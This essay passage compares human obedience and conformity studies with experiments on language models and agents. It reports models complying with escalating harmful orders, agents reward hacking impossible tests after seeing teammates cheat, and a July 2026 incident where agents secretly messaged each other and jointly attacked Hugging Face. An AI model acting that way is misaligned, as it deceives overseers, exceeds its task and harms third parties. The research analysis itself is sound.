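The subjects showed little wish to hurt anyone. When they could choose the shock level themselves, 39 of 40 stopped short of the maximum. In one of the two versions that Haslam and colleagues left out, the experimenter told the subject to stop while the learner urged him to continue, and all 20 subjects stopped. Major Trapp also offered his men a choice at Józefów, and most of them still shot, which complicates the comparison. But to refuse, they had to step out of line in front of their comrades, while a subject who chose his own shock level could keep it low without confronting anybody.

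The 14 properties don't include the size of the steps, so these comparisons can't test a plausible explanation that textbooks often give for Milgram's result. According to that explanation, subjects kept going because the shocks increased gradually, in 15-volt increments, which never gave them an obvious place to stop.

### What the obedient subjects thought they were doing

Some subjects may have continued because they didn't believe in the shocks. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, who compared subjects' beliefs with the shocks they gave. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed that they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. In an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded just after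 the sessions, most of the obedient subjects justified continuing by saying they had thought the learner was not really being harmed, according to PsyPost.

This weakens the claim that most ordinary people will kill a stranger on request, but subjects could only be asked what they believed after the session. By then, a man who had given 450 volts had a strong reason to say, and perhaps to think, that he had seen through the deception. General disbelief also does not fit well with how much the results varied between conditions. If subjects thought the experiment was staged, having to hold the learner's hand to a plate should not have made so many of them refuse, unless the contact made the pain more convincing. Doubt probably raised the number of subjects who obeyed, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

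Robbins used a review of the recordings by Kaposi and Sumeghy, who asked instead whether the obedient subjects had really followed instructions. The teacher had to complete five steps for every shock: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes their findings from 136 recordings of four versions of the experiment close to the standard one. No subject who went to the end had followed the whole procedure throughout. These obedient subjects broke it in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 per cent for subjects who eventually quit, before they refused. Several of those who quit had followed every step until then.

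In obedient sessions, the teacher's most frequent violation was reading the next question while the learner screamed. The learner could not have heard it, so he was bound to fail and receive another shock.

Part of the gap between the two groups may come from timing, because violations became much more common as the protests grew louder, and quitters left before the final shocks. Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge that they can't tell from the recordings whether a subject skipped steps out of panic, forgetfulness or a wish to get it over with. They suggest that the experimenter's silence about the broken rules had a coercive effect, because the subject could no longer tell what the rules were, only that the shocks had to continue.

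This finding fits poorly with the leading alternative to Milgram's account. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam who pooled the versions) think subjects continued because they identified with the experimenter and his science. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) explains their term "engaged followership" as a willingness to do bad things that seem morally good because they serve a greater cause. They and a colleague asked psychologists and students how strongly a teacher would identify with the experimenter in 15 of the versions, and found more obedience where the raters expected more identification. However, the raters were outsiders guessing what subjects felt.

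Robbins reports that Reicher and Haslam also point out that the fourth prod is the only direct order and that nobody continued after hearing it. An appeal to the needs of the experiment worked better than a command. But the experimenter used the fourth prod only on people who had already resisted the other three. These were the most determined refusers in the sample, so a fourth polite request might have failed too.

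Someone committed to science ought to care whether the memory test works, so participants who shouted questions over a man's screams do not seem to have been motivated by the research. They might still have identified with the experimenter, or lost track of the task under stress. Caspar has since run obedience experiments in which participants give real shocks, which removes the doubt about whether they believe the shocks are real. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* reports that brain activity differed between shocks that participants gave under orders and shocks they chose to give. This suggests that acting under orders puts people in a different state, but it does not show whether that state is loyalty, resignation or something else.

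### Eleven models and twelve buttons

In an early experiment, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) used a language model to predict how human subjects would behave. For *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, they had text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, write what a simulated participant did at each of the 30 shock levels. A separate step classified each piece of text as describing a shock or not. Seventy-five of the 100 simulated participants continued to the highest shock level, which is fairly close to Milgram's 26 of 40. A novelist who knew Milgram's work could predict this as well without any change in their own values, so the result is not evidence that the model's values collapsed.

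Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, put the model in the teacher's role. A program supplied the experimenter's and the learner's lines from a fixed script. In each round the experimenter read out two words, and the learner, Bob, repeated them in the right or the wrong order. After a wrong answer, the experimenter told the model to press the next of 12 numbered buttons. The model had to begin its reply with one word for pressing or another for refusing, and could then comment freely. After the model pressed button 11, Bob stopped responding, and the program counted his silence as an error.

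When the model refused, the program responded with up to five increasingly insistent prods. If the model gave in and later refused another button, the program did not go back to the mildest prod. A run ended when the model had withstood all five prods, pressed button 12, or given too many replies in the wrong format.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy varied three things:

- **Comments.** The program either kept the model's comments in the conversation or deleted them, leaving only the words for pressing and refusing.
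- **Shutdown threat.** The last prod was either Milgram's "no other choice" line or a threat to shut the model down.
- **Forced presses.** In half the conditions, the program inserted a press on every odd-numbered punishment as if the model had chosen it.

Combining these gave eight conditions. With 11 open models and 30 runs of each model in each condition, the total was 2,640 runs.

Their abstract reports that "most models reached or approached the final shock level before refusing". That is true if each model is judged by the highest button it pressed in any of its 30 runs, but a single unusual run can determine that result. Counting how often each model gave the final shock gives a different impression. The condition closest to Milgram's keeps the comments and has no shutdown threat or forced presses. The table gives results for that condition and for two others that each differ from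 it in one way.

| Model | Average highest button, closest condition | Final shocks in 30 runs, closest condition | Final shocks, comments deleted | Final shocks, forced presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 11.9 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 10.8 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 10.4 | 15 | 30 | 27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.0 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.4 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
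| Mistral Small 24B | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the closest condition, models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 runs, or about 20 per cent. Across all eight conditions, they gave it in 800 of 2,640 runs, or about 30 per cent. In Milgram's experiment, 65 per cent of the men gave it, but the percentages aren't strictly comparable because the models had 12 buttons and Milgram's machine had 30 switches (Pihlakas and Dagohoy give the number as 20). The most striking result is how much the models differed, which makes the average a poor guide to whether any one of them will obey. In the closest condition, three models accounted for 63 of the 65 runs that reached the final shock, and six models never gave it.

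The experimenter's prods never changed what Gemma did in the closest condition. In 15 of the 30 runs, the initial instructions were enough for it to press all 12 buttons without refusing once. In the other 15, it refused at some point and kept refusing after every prod. MiniMax usually refused at the first or second button, but in one run it pressed all 12 without objecting.

LFM2 behaved more like the familiar picture of a Milgram subject. It typically first refused around button 9, then gave in after about two prods in the runs it finished. Nine of the 11 models gave in to a prod at least once in this condition, so the pressure had some effect, but it seldom got a model to continue to the end.

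The shutdown threat made almost no difference overall, with 406 final shocks when it was included and 394 when it was not. This is unsurprising, because a model heard the threat only after its fifth refusal, and most runs that reached button 12 never got that far. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models care about being shut down.

A technical fault complicates the results for the two gpt-oss models. In the closest condition, nearly 40 per cent of their replies broke the required format. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these were refusals, although they have not checked. The program discarded these replies and asked again, and the model sometimes complied. Some of gpt-oss-20B's 20 final shocks may therefore have followed a discarded refusal. A person running an automated system could get a harmful action in the same way without anyone applying pressure.

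Pihlakas and Dagohoy also write that models complied while expressing distress, "just like human subjects did". They found such expressions in the transcripts but have not counted them, and they ran no significance tests. Because the random seeds repeat, each set of 30 runs covers only ten different question sequences, each used three times.

### Repetition and commitment

DeepSeek-V3 never got past button 10 when its comments stayed in the conversation. When they were deleted, it gave the final shock in 18 of 30 runs, even though the orders and Bob's replies were the same.

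Pihlakas and Dagohoy trace this to next-token prediction. After several rounds, the context contains a long series of button presses, and the most likely continuation is another press. They hypothesize that this "token-level pattern continuation" can override the model's assessment of the situation, including how much worse the eleventh shock is than the first. Deleting the comments makes the series more uniform, so it should strengthen the effect. When the program deleted comments, the average highest button pressed went up in seven of the 11 models and fell slightly in the other four.

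There is a more ordinary explanation for DeepSeek's change than repetition. The deleted comments presumably included misgivings about hurting Bob, and a model that can no longer read its misgivings loses a reason to stop. The results with forced presses don't show which explanation is right. Forced presses raised the number of final shocks from 65 to 101 when the comments were kept and there was no threat, but they also halved the number of presses the model had to choose for itself, which gave it fewer chances to refuse.

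Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose a better test for future work, which would hide all the model's past actions. If repetition drives compliance, the model should then comply less. Researchers could also ask for button 12 at the start, without building up to it. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that small steps led any model to do something it would otherwise have refused.

Other research suggests that steps and repetition do matter. Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite Anil and colleagues (2024), who filled a model's context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Models then answered requests they would normally refuse, and did so more often when given more examples. The method used no authority figure, and the examples did not have to escalate. Li and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a refused request into harmless-looking parts raised compliance by 16 per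 cent on average. Their result is closer to the usual explanation of Milgram, in which no single step seems bad enough to refuse.

The human explanation depends on what earlier acts mean to the person who did them. A man who has given a 285-volt shock and considers stopping at 300 has to ask himself why 285 was all right. Psychologists call the discomfort of such conflicting thoughts cognitive dissonance, and he can reduce it by carrying on and deciding that the shocks must be acceptable. He may also feel that he should finish because he has come so far, which is the sunk cost fallacy. Both explanations require him to regard the earlier shocks as his own and to mind having given them.

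Pattern continuation requires only that the earlier presses appear in the text, so in principle it could be distinguished from commitment. If someone seizes a person's hand and uses it to give a shock, that person has no reason to justify the shock, whereas a model continuing a pattern should respond to earlier presses no matter who made them. The forced presses look like a test of this, but the program attributed them to the model, so a model that did feel something like commitment could not have known they weren't its own. Labelling some of them as another agent's presses would be more informative.

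Milgram's subjects may also have been acting partly out of habit rather than deciding at each step to continue. In the recordings, obedient subjects kept pressing the lever reliably but stopped following the rest of the procedure properly, and they did not return to the proper steps even when the learner fell silent and the noise no longer distracted them. If this was habit, people may resemble models most when they are deliberating least.

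### The Haifa experiment

Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, described another version of Milgram's experiment in the Calcalist interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team tested several AI agents, including two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese open model Kimi. The researchers told each agent that it was the teacher in a memory experiment and that a real student sat in the next room. They did not say it was a simulation. In 79 per cent of 80 runs, the agent continued to 450 volts.

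Afterwards, the researchers asked the agents to judge the morality of their own actions. The agents consistently rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. Ben-Zion concludes that the agents understood right and wrong and obeyed anyway.

The researchers told any model that declined because it was an AI to imagine being human, which is a strong reason not to read the 79 per cent as a measure of the models' own values. Such a refusal may have had nothing to do with ethics, since a chatbot can sensibly object that it cannot physically press a switch. But the instruction replaces the Assistant with a human volunteer in a 1960s laboratory, and a model that plays that part accurately would be expected to go to 450 volts most of the time. The effect on the result depends heavily on how many runs needed the instruction, which Ben-Zion does not report.

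The later moral judgements are also weaker evidence than they seem. A model can easily rank three voltages by how bad they are, even if that ranking had no influence on what it did earlier. Milgram's subjects could have ranked them too. To show that an agent acted against a value it held, researchers would need evidence that the value affected the agent during the session, such as hesitation that grew with the voltage or reasons against the shock in its reasoning.

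Kimi appears in both studies, and the results are hard to reconcile. Kimi-K2.5 never gave the final shock in its 240 runs for Pihlakas and Dagohoy. If the Haifa team divided its 80 runs equally among only the four agents Ben-Zion names, Kimi must have gone to 450 volts at least a few times, because the other three could account for no more than 75 per cent of the runs. The teams may have used different versions of Kimi. The wording of the scenario, or the invitation to be human, may also explain the difference.

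Milgram varied the experimenter's authority by sending him out of the room or replacing him with another volunteer, but neither team did anything similar. The closest evidence comes from a separate study that Burton reports in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, in which lower-status agents were more likely than higher-status agents to comply with harmful requests. This supports the idea that rank itself affects models, though the reason could be that human writing is full of subordinates who do as they are told.

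### A famous script with no victim

Milgram's obedience experiment is almost certainly in a language model's training data. For this reason, Aher and colleagues built a second obedience scenario with a different set-up in 2022. Pihlakas and Dagohoy changed the number of buttons but kept the word pairs, the shocks and some of the prods, so a psychology student would still easily recognise the experiment.

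Recognizing the Milgram experiment could make a model more or less likely to obey. The model might continue the story as it usually goes, with the teacher reaching the last switch, or it might refuse because it can tell this is a test and recalls that writers on Milgram generally think the teacher should have stopped. The refusals by Kimi and Llama are therefore no more reliable as evidence of good values than LFM2's shocks are as evidence of bad ones. A fair test would keep the structure of orders and small steps but use a setting nobody has written about, perhaps one where a manager asks an agent to gradually tighten the terms of a stranger's loan.

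A model may also treat the exchange as fiction. Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that the models thought the shocks "were or could have been real", but they report no measurement of this. Milgram's critics raised the same doubt about his volunteers, and Murata's comparison gave them some evidence, since volunteers who believed the shocks were real usually gave lower ones. Researchers could make a similar comparison with models by varying how realistic the scenario is, or by looking for remarks about role-play in the models' reasoning. If the models that treat Bob as a real person are the ones that stop, many of the final shocks are closer to role-play than to moral collapse.

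The volunteers at Yale had met the learner and seen the straps, but a model receives only lines of text labelled with the learner's name and cannot check whether he exists. Milgram's results suggest that this distance should make obedience easier. Scientific American describes an unpublished pilot in which the teachers heard nothing from the learner in the next room, and almost all of them went to 450 volts. Compared with those teachers, the six models that never gave Bob, their learner, the last shock seem very reluctant, unless they had guessed what the experiment was.

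## Following the group

Most people look at what others are doing before they act, so a norm can flip within days, as it did in Shyanda, even if few people's values change.

### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the simplest model of this in 1978. In it, each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The threshold reflects everything the person hopes for or fears from joining, so it doesn't measure how much they like rioting.

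Suppose that each of 100 people will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and that their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, which raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins.

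More generally, let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people are rioting now, F(n) will be rioting a moment later, and the riot stops growing when

F(n) = n

In the first crowd, F(n) is always n + 1 until everyone has joined. In the second, F(1) = 1, so the riot stops at one person. Granovetter said a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical.

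People can also follow others in refusing. At Józefów, most of the men who accepted Major Trapp's offer did so only after he had protected the first man to step out. If Trapp had let the captain keep berating that man, perhaps nobody else would have stepped out.

Nobody can measure thresholds beforehand, so the model can be fitted to almost any outcome afterwards. It also assumes that people react only to how many others are taking part. In Rwanda, a burgomaster's support for the attackers and the fear of violence from other Hutu probably each lowered many thresholds at once. The model therefore shows that a norm can collapse without a change in values, but not that this happened in any particular village.

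### Hidden opinions and conditional preferences

The economist Timur Kuran explained where some thresholds come from. He used the term preference falsification for misstating one's preferences in public to avoid disapproval or punishment. His best-known example is the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. Many citizens disliked their government but kept quiet because their neighbours appeared to support it. Each person who protested made it a little safer for the next to speak out. Hardly anyone predicted the collapse, because the people who would bring it about had been hiding their opinions.

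Preference falsification can also hide cruelty. If many people privately despise a minority but think others would condemn them for saying so, their society will look tolerant until they find out how many others agree. McDoom's survey fits this reading, since most Hutu respondents recalled regarding all Tutsi as the enemy. Once killing becomes the public norm, people who are horrified by it have to hide their opinions instead.

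The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm in terms of conditional preferences. A person prefers to follow the rule provided that she expects enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and enough others to think that she should (a normative expectation). *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) scores the two expectations separately when simulating agents that decide whether to break traffic rules, because what people do and what they approve of can differ. Someone who would follow the rule regardless of what others did or thought is following a personal moral rule, not a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

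Her definition suggests an experiment in which researchers change only what people believe about others and see whether their conduct changes. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin did this shortly before the 2016 American presidential election. They recruited 458 people from eight strongly Republican states and offered each a small bonus for authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. They promised some participants anonymity and told others that a member of the research team might contact them about their answers. Among those promised anonymity, 54 per cent authorised the donation, compared with 34 per cent of those told they might be contacted.

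The economists told another group beforehand that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. In that group the gap disappeared, as 47 per cent authorised the donation in private and 46 per cent did so when they might have to discuss it. After Trump's victory, the gap also disappeared among people who had not read the forecast.

Private support did not rise when people read the forecast, so the forecast doesn't seem to have made them more hostile to immigrants. It made them more willing to show hostility they already felt. This is good evidence that a single piece of news can weaken a norm within minutes, but authorising a small donation is far from joining an attack. The participants also stopped hiding something they were already willing to do in private, whereas many people who join a massacre would never have killed anyone on their own.

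### What a model can know about others

A language model learns about its peers only through text in its context, such as a message from another AI agent, a record of other agents' work, or a report of what other companies do. A researcher can therefore easily run a controlled experiment by changing one line and leaving everything else the same.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models play Penny, a purchasing bot in a simulated company. Penny had to choose a supplier for toner cartridges, a purchase covered by an environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. A model complied if it recommended a certified supplier. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the fine, and what else Penny knew, and ran each condition 25 times.

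Wording and context had large effects on compliance. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt said the regulation required certified suppliers. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34 per cent of the time. With a more neutral wording of the rule and the same weak enforcement, adding an employee's urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance rate to 9 per cent or less.

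News about peers mainly raised compliance. Under weak enforcement, telling models that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8 to 92 per cent in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 per cent in Gemini. Telling them that another company had escaped an audit reliably lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron and 28 in Grok.

However, a fined competitor is evidence about the risk of punishment, and Penny could respond to that risk without being influenced by what other companies do. The competitor that escaped punishment is closer to a bad example, and most models did not clearly follow it. Okamoto and colleagues think some models treated the escape as a sign of what is normal, but it also made a fine look less likely, and their experiment can't separate the two effects.

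### Agreeing with a wrong majority

Psychologists usually study conformity with a task that Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. A volunteer says which of three lines matches a fourth, after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. The right answer is obvious, so a volunteer who agrees with the actors is probably giving in to them.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, replaced Asch's lines with sentences that had a missing word. To find out which words each model favoured, they asked six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to fill each blank 100 times. They then offered the models a choice of words, first with no other answers shown and then with answers from one, two, five or ten invented participants who all chose the same less popular word.

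When the group chose a word that the model had sometimes supplied itself, the model picked that word more often, by 22 percentage points with one participant and 49 with ten. When a group of ten chose a word that the model had never supplied but that was close in meaning to its favourite, the increase was 30 points. There was no increase for a word that gave the sentence a largely different meaning. These models seem to have used the group to choose between reasonable answers, such as whether to call a surgeon "calm" or "composed", which is hardly a failure of judgement.

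Less capable models sometimes give up a correct answer for a wrong one. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models nine tasks with definite answers, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to it 13.3 per cent of the time. Soffer and colleagues then labelled the peers as members of the model's own group or another group, and compared the results with those of a 1990 experiment on people by Dominic Abrams and colleagues.

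| Who gives the wrong answer | People who conform | Models that conform |
|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group label | 32% | 13.3% |
| Members of the subject's own group | 58% | 16.7% |
| Members of another group | 8% | 7.6% |

Group labels changed conformity in the same direction in humans and models, although the own-group effect was much smaller in models. Even a meaningless division reduced conformity, which fell to 4.2 per cent when Soffer and colleagues put the model in "Group Blue" and all its peers in "Group Green".

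People and models responded differently when somebody broke the consensus. In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. When models faced a majority from their own group, an ally from that group made almost no difference, and an ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4 per cent. An ally makes disagreeing less frightening for a person, but doesn't seem to have had a comparable effect on the models. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering halved their conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7 per cent.

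### Teammates who cheat

Reward hacking is more relevant to moral collapse than choosing the wrong word, which harms nobody and breaks no rule. It means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded, for example by writing a program that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Working alone, agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The model's parameters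 stayed the same throughout, so rule-following collapsed without any retraining.

Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, which comes close to measuring thresholds.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of these agents cheated without an example or after seeing just one. Granovetter's crowd needs someone ready to join at every step, but a team of agents like these could turn to cheating almost immediately. Yehia and colleagues cite a related finding by Ashery and colleagues (2025) that small adversarial minorities could overturn the conventions a population of language models had developed.

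Cheating spread more slowly when nothing in the record was marked as accepted. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and showed each agent the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Forty-four per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents planted in the network posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

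It is less clear that the agents were following their peers. A teammate's cheat also shows how to pass an impossible test, and most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it "rejected". Showing lone agents the cheating code without naming an author raised cheating from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60, and attributing the code to a teammate made no further difference. When agents had no teammate's work to see, adding one sentence to the instructions to tell them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. Most of the effect of a teammate's cheat could therefore come from learning what works and what the grader will accept.

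Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, largely ruled out the first of these explanations by giving each agent in a team a different problem, so that nobody could copy a teammate's code. They also wanted to address an old problem in criminology. Young offenders tend to have friends who offend, but people choose their friends, so the friends may not be the cause. They therefore assigned a scripted teammate at random to each of 420 teams of three agents running the same model. The teammate either said that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", said that it had reported the faulty test honestly, or stayed silent.

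Agents cheated 62.9 per cent of the time with a silent teammate, 66.2 per cent with a cheating one and 55.7 per cent with an honest one. These differences are small on average, but models varied widely.

| Model | Honest teammate | Silent teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.0% | 78.3% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
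| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.3% | 100% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek behaved much like a person with a conditional preference. GPT-5.6 Sol had usually written its cheat before the teammate posted, and it never read the message. The two Claude models nearly always read the message and never cheated, and in most of their final reports they told the user what the teammate had done. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments either. The Claude models seem to follow an unconditional rule, but this may not hold for other versions or other tasks. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

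Some of the agents that cheated also adopted the excuse. With a cheating teammate, 13.7 per cent of those that cheated described cheating as normal practice, compared with 3.4 per cent with a silent one. Some were echoing the teammate's message, but they usually replaced "everyone" with their own group. One Kimi agent referred to "the team norm", although only one teammate had said anything. Villagers in Shyanda had more evidence of a new norm, from the burgomaster's office and several search parties.

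### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and many had tasks they could not solve in the way the instructions required. Some found a way to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed the messages and about 1,300 transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

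Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board. Within days they had personal mailboxes, a system of holds and vetoes, and coordinators who handed out work. On 11 July, after one agent showed that the attack could work, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

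This appears to be the fastest and most complete moral collapse described so far, but Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents to a single unreleased OpenAI model. When 90 per cent of a group of copies does something, it may be closer to one decision made hundreds of times than to hundreds of men with different histories each going along, as when 90 per cent of a police battalion shoots. The copies had different tasks and varied by chance, but they had the same training, and many were stuck on the same kind of problem.

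Several findings suggest that the agents shared a disposition. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about how their work would be scored, while 21 mentioned helping peers or the group and 25 an assignment from another agent. The researchers did not check these tags carefully. Agents also came up with the same ideas independently. Two of them invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing about the first.

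The 90 per cent figure also comes from a selected group. Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, and the transcripts include only agents that used it. Research on delinquent friends has the same problem, and here nobody assigned the peers at random.

Other findings are hard to explain unless the agents influenced each other. Agents took on experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Recruiters pressed reluctant agents to keep their promises, and one agent that had been delaying apparently gave way. Agents sometimes restrained each other too. When one asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first dropped it. Yet Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused on ethical grounds to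 take any part in the attack, and they found none that tried to alert a human.

The most likely explanation is that a shared disposition brought the agents to the board and made them respond alike, while communication gave them a common target and turned separate attempts at cheating into one large attack. One way to test this would be to give fresh copies of the model the same information in a plain document, with no sign that other agents were involved. If the copies joined the attack just as readily, the other agents would have mattered only as a source of information. The investigators could not run this test because they had no access to the unreleased model.

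Copying also affects how suddenly a norm can change. If every member of a group has exactly the same threshold for joining a change, it can't spread gradually from people who join early to those who are more hesitant. No one joins until the threshold is reached, and then everyone does. A population of near-identical agents may therefore look very reliable until nearly all of it fails.

### The objection that a model has no peers

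Some people reject the whole comparison because a model has no peer group. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou write that social pressure has no meaningful analogue in language models. A policeman who left the line at Józefów had to eat and sleep among the men he had left. A model does not live among other agents or need their company, and nothing obvious happens to it if they think badly of it.

The experiments refute the objection if it means that other agents can't influence a model's conduct. Ozer and colleagues assigned the teammate at random and changed only its message, and DeepSeek's cheating rate rose from 45 to 98 per cent.

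A better version of the argument is that the group does influence models, but only by giving them information. Much of the evidence supports this. Models moved towards plausible answers and ignored implausible ones, copied cheating code whether or not it had an author, and were no more likely to resist the group when they had an ally. Vaid also found that a chat message from the cheater endorsing its own cheat had no effect, though one would expect such encouragement to sway somebody who wanted to belong.

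The main difficulty for this version is that an arbitrary group label cut conformity by more than two-thirds, even though being in Group Green has no bearing on whether a peer is right. Models may have learned from human writing that people discount outsiders, and may reproduce that pattern without any group loyalty or wish to fit in.

Researchers could build on the donation experiment to test for social pressure. They could show a model the same majority twice, telling it once that the other agents will see its answer and once that they won't. A difference between the model's two responses would be hard to attribute to information from the majority, because the majority's answer would be equally informative both times. It still wouldn't show that the model feared anything, since a model could have learned from human writing that people speak differently in public.

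Kuran's account is the hardest to apply to language models, because preference falsification requires a person to keep a private preference while hiding it. The agents that noted the attack was out of scope and then joined it raised and overrode the objection in the same private reasoning, where they had no peers to please, even though they might look like people acting against their own judgement.

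The influence of a model's peers can also largely disappear when the text that carried it is removed. Vaid gave agents that had seen an accepted cheat a second problem with an empty record, and 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the 32 per cent for notes from agents that had seen no cheat.

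## Taking on an assigned role

Policemen and burgomasters organised much of the killing in Poland and Rwanda, and their positions carried expectations about how to behave. People in such positions also have superiors and colleagues, so it is hard to say how much the position itself influences their behaviour. Psychologists tried to find out by giving people roles at random.

### The Stanford prison

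In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University. There were 24 volunteers, all young men, according to *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* (Perry, 2025). Some became guards and others prisoners. People remember the guards growing increasingly brutal, and the prisoners becoming passive and beginning to show signs of psychological disturbance, according to *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (Reicher and Haslam, 2006). Zimbardo had planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days.

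Zimbardo and his colleagues concluded that the guards' aggression was a "'natural' consequence of being in the uniform of a 'guard'" and using the power that came with it. On this view, nobody needs to tell a guard to be cruel, and almost anyone would become cruel in his place. Reicher and Haslam object that this would leave people with little responsibility for what they do in a role and make it harder to hold tyrants to account.

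The experimenters told the guards in the Stanford Prison Experiment how to behave. In a briefing, Zimbardo said that they could make the prisoners feel bored and somewhat afraid, and could create the impression that the guards and the experimenters controlled their lives completely. "We're going to take away their individuality in various ways," he said. The French science historian Thibault Le Texier set out the case against the study in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* and in a 2018 book. According to Perry, the book documents that the experimenters coached the guards to dehumanise the prisoners. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* describes recordings, released by the Stanford library decades later, that led another group of researchers also to conclude that the role alone had not made the guards cruel. Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo's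 Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* calls the study a drama that its subjects enacted, and the British Psychological Society's *Tyranny revisited* points out that the findings never appeared in a peer-reviewed psychology journal.

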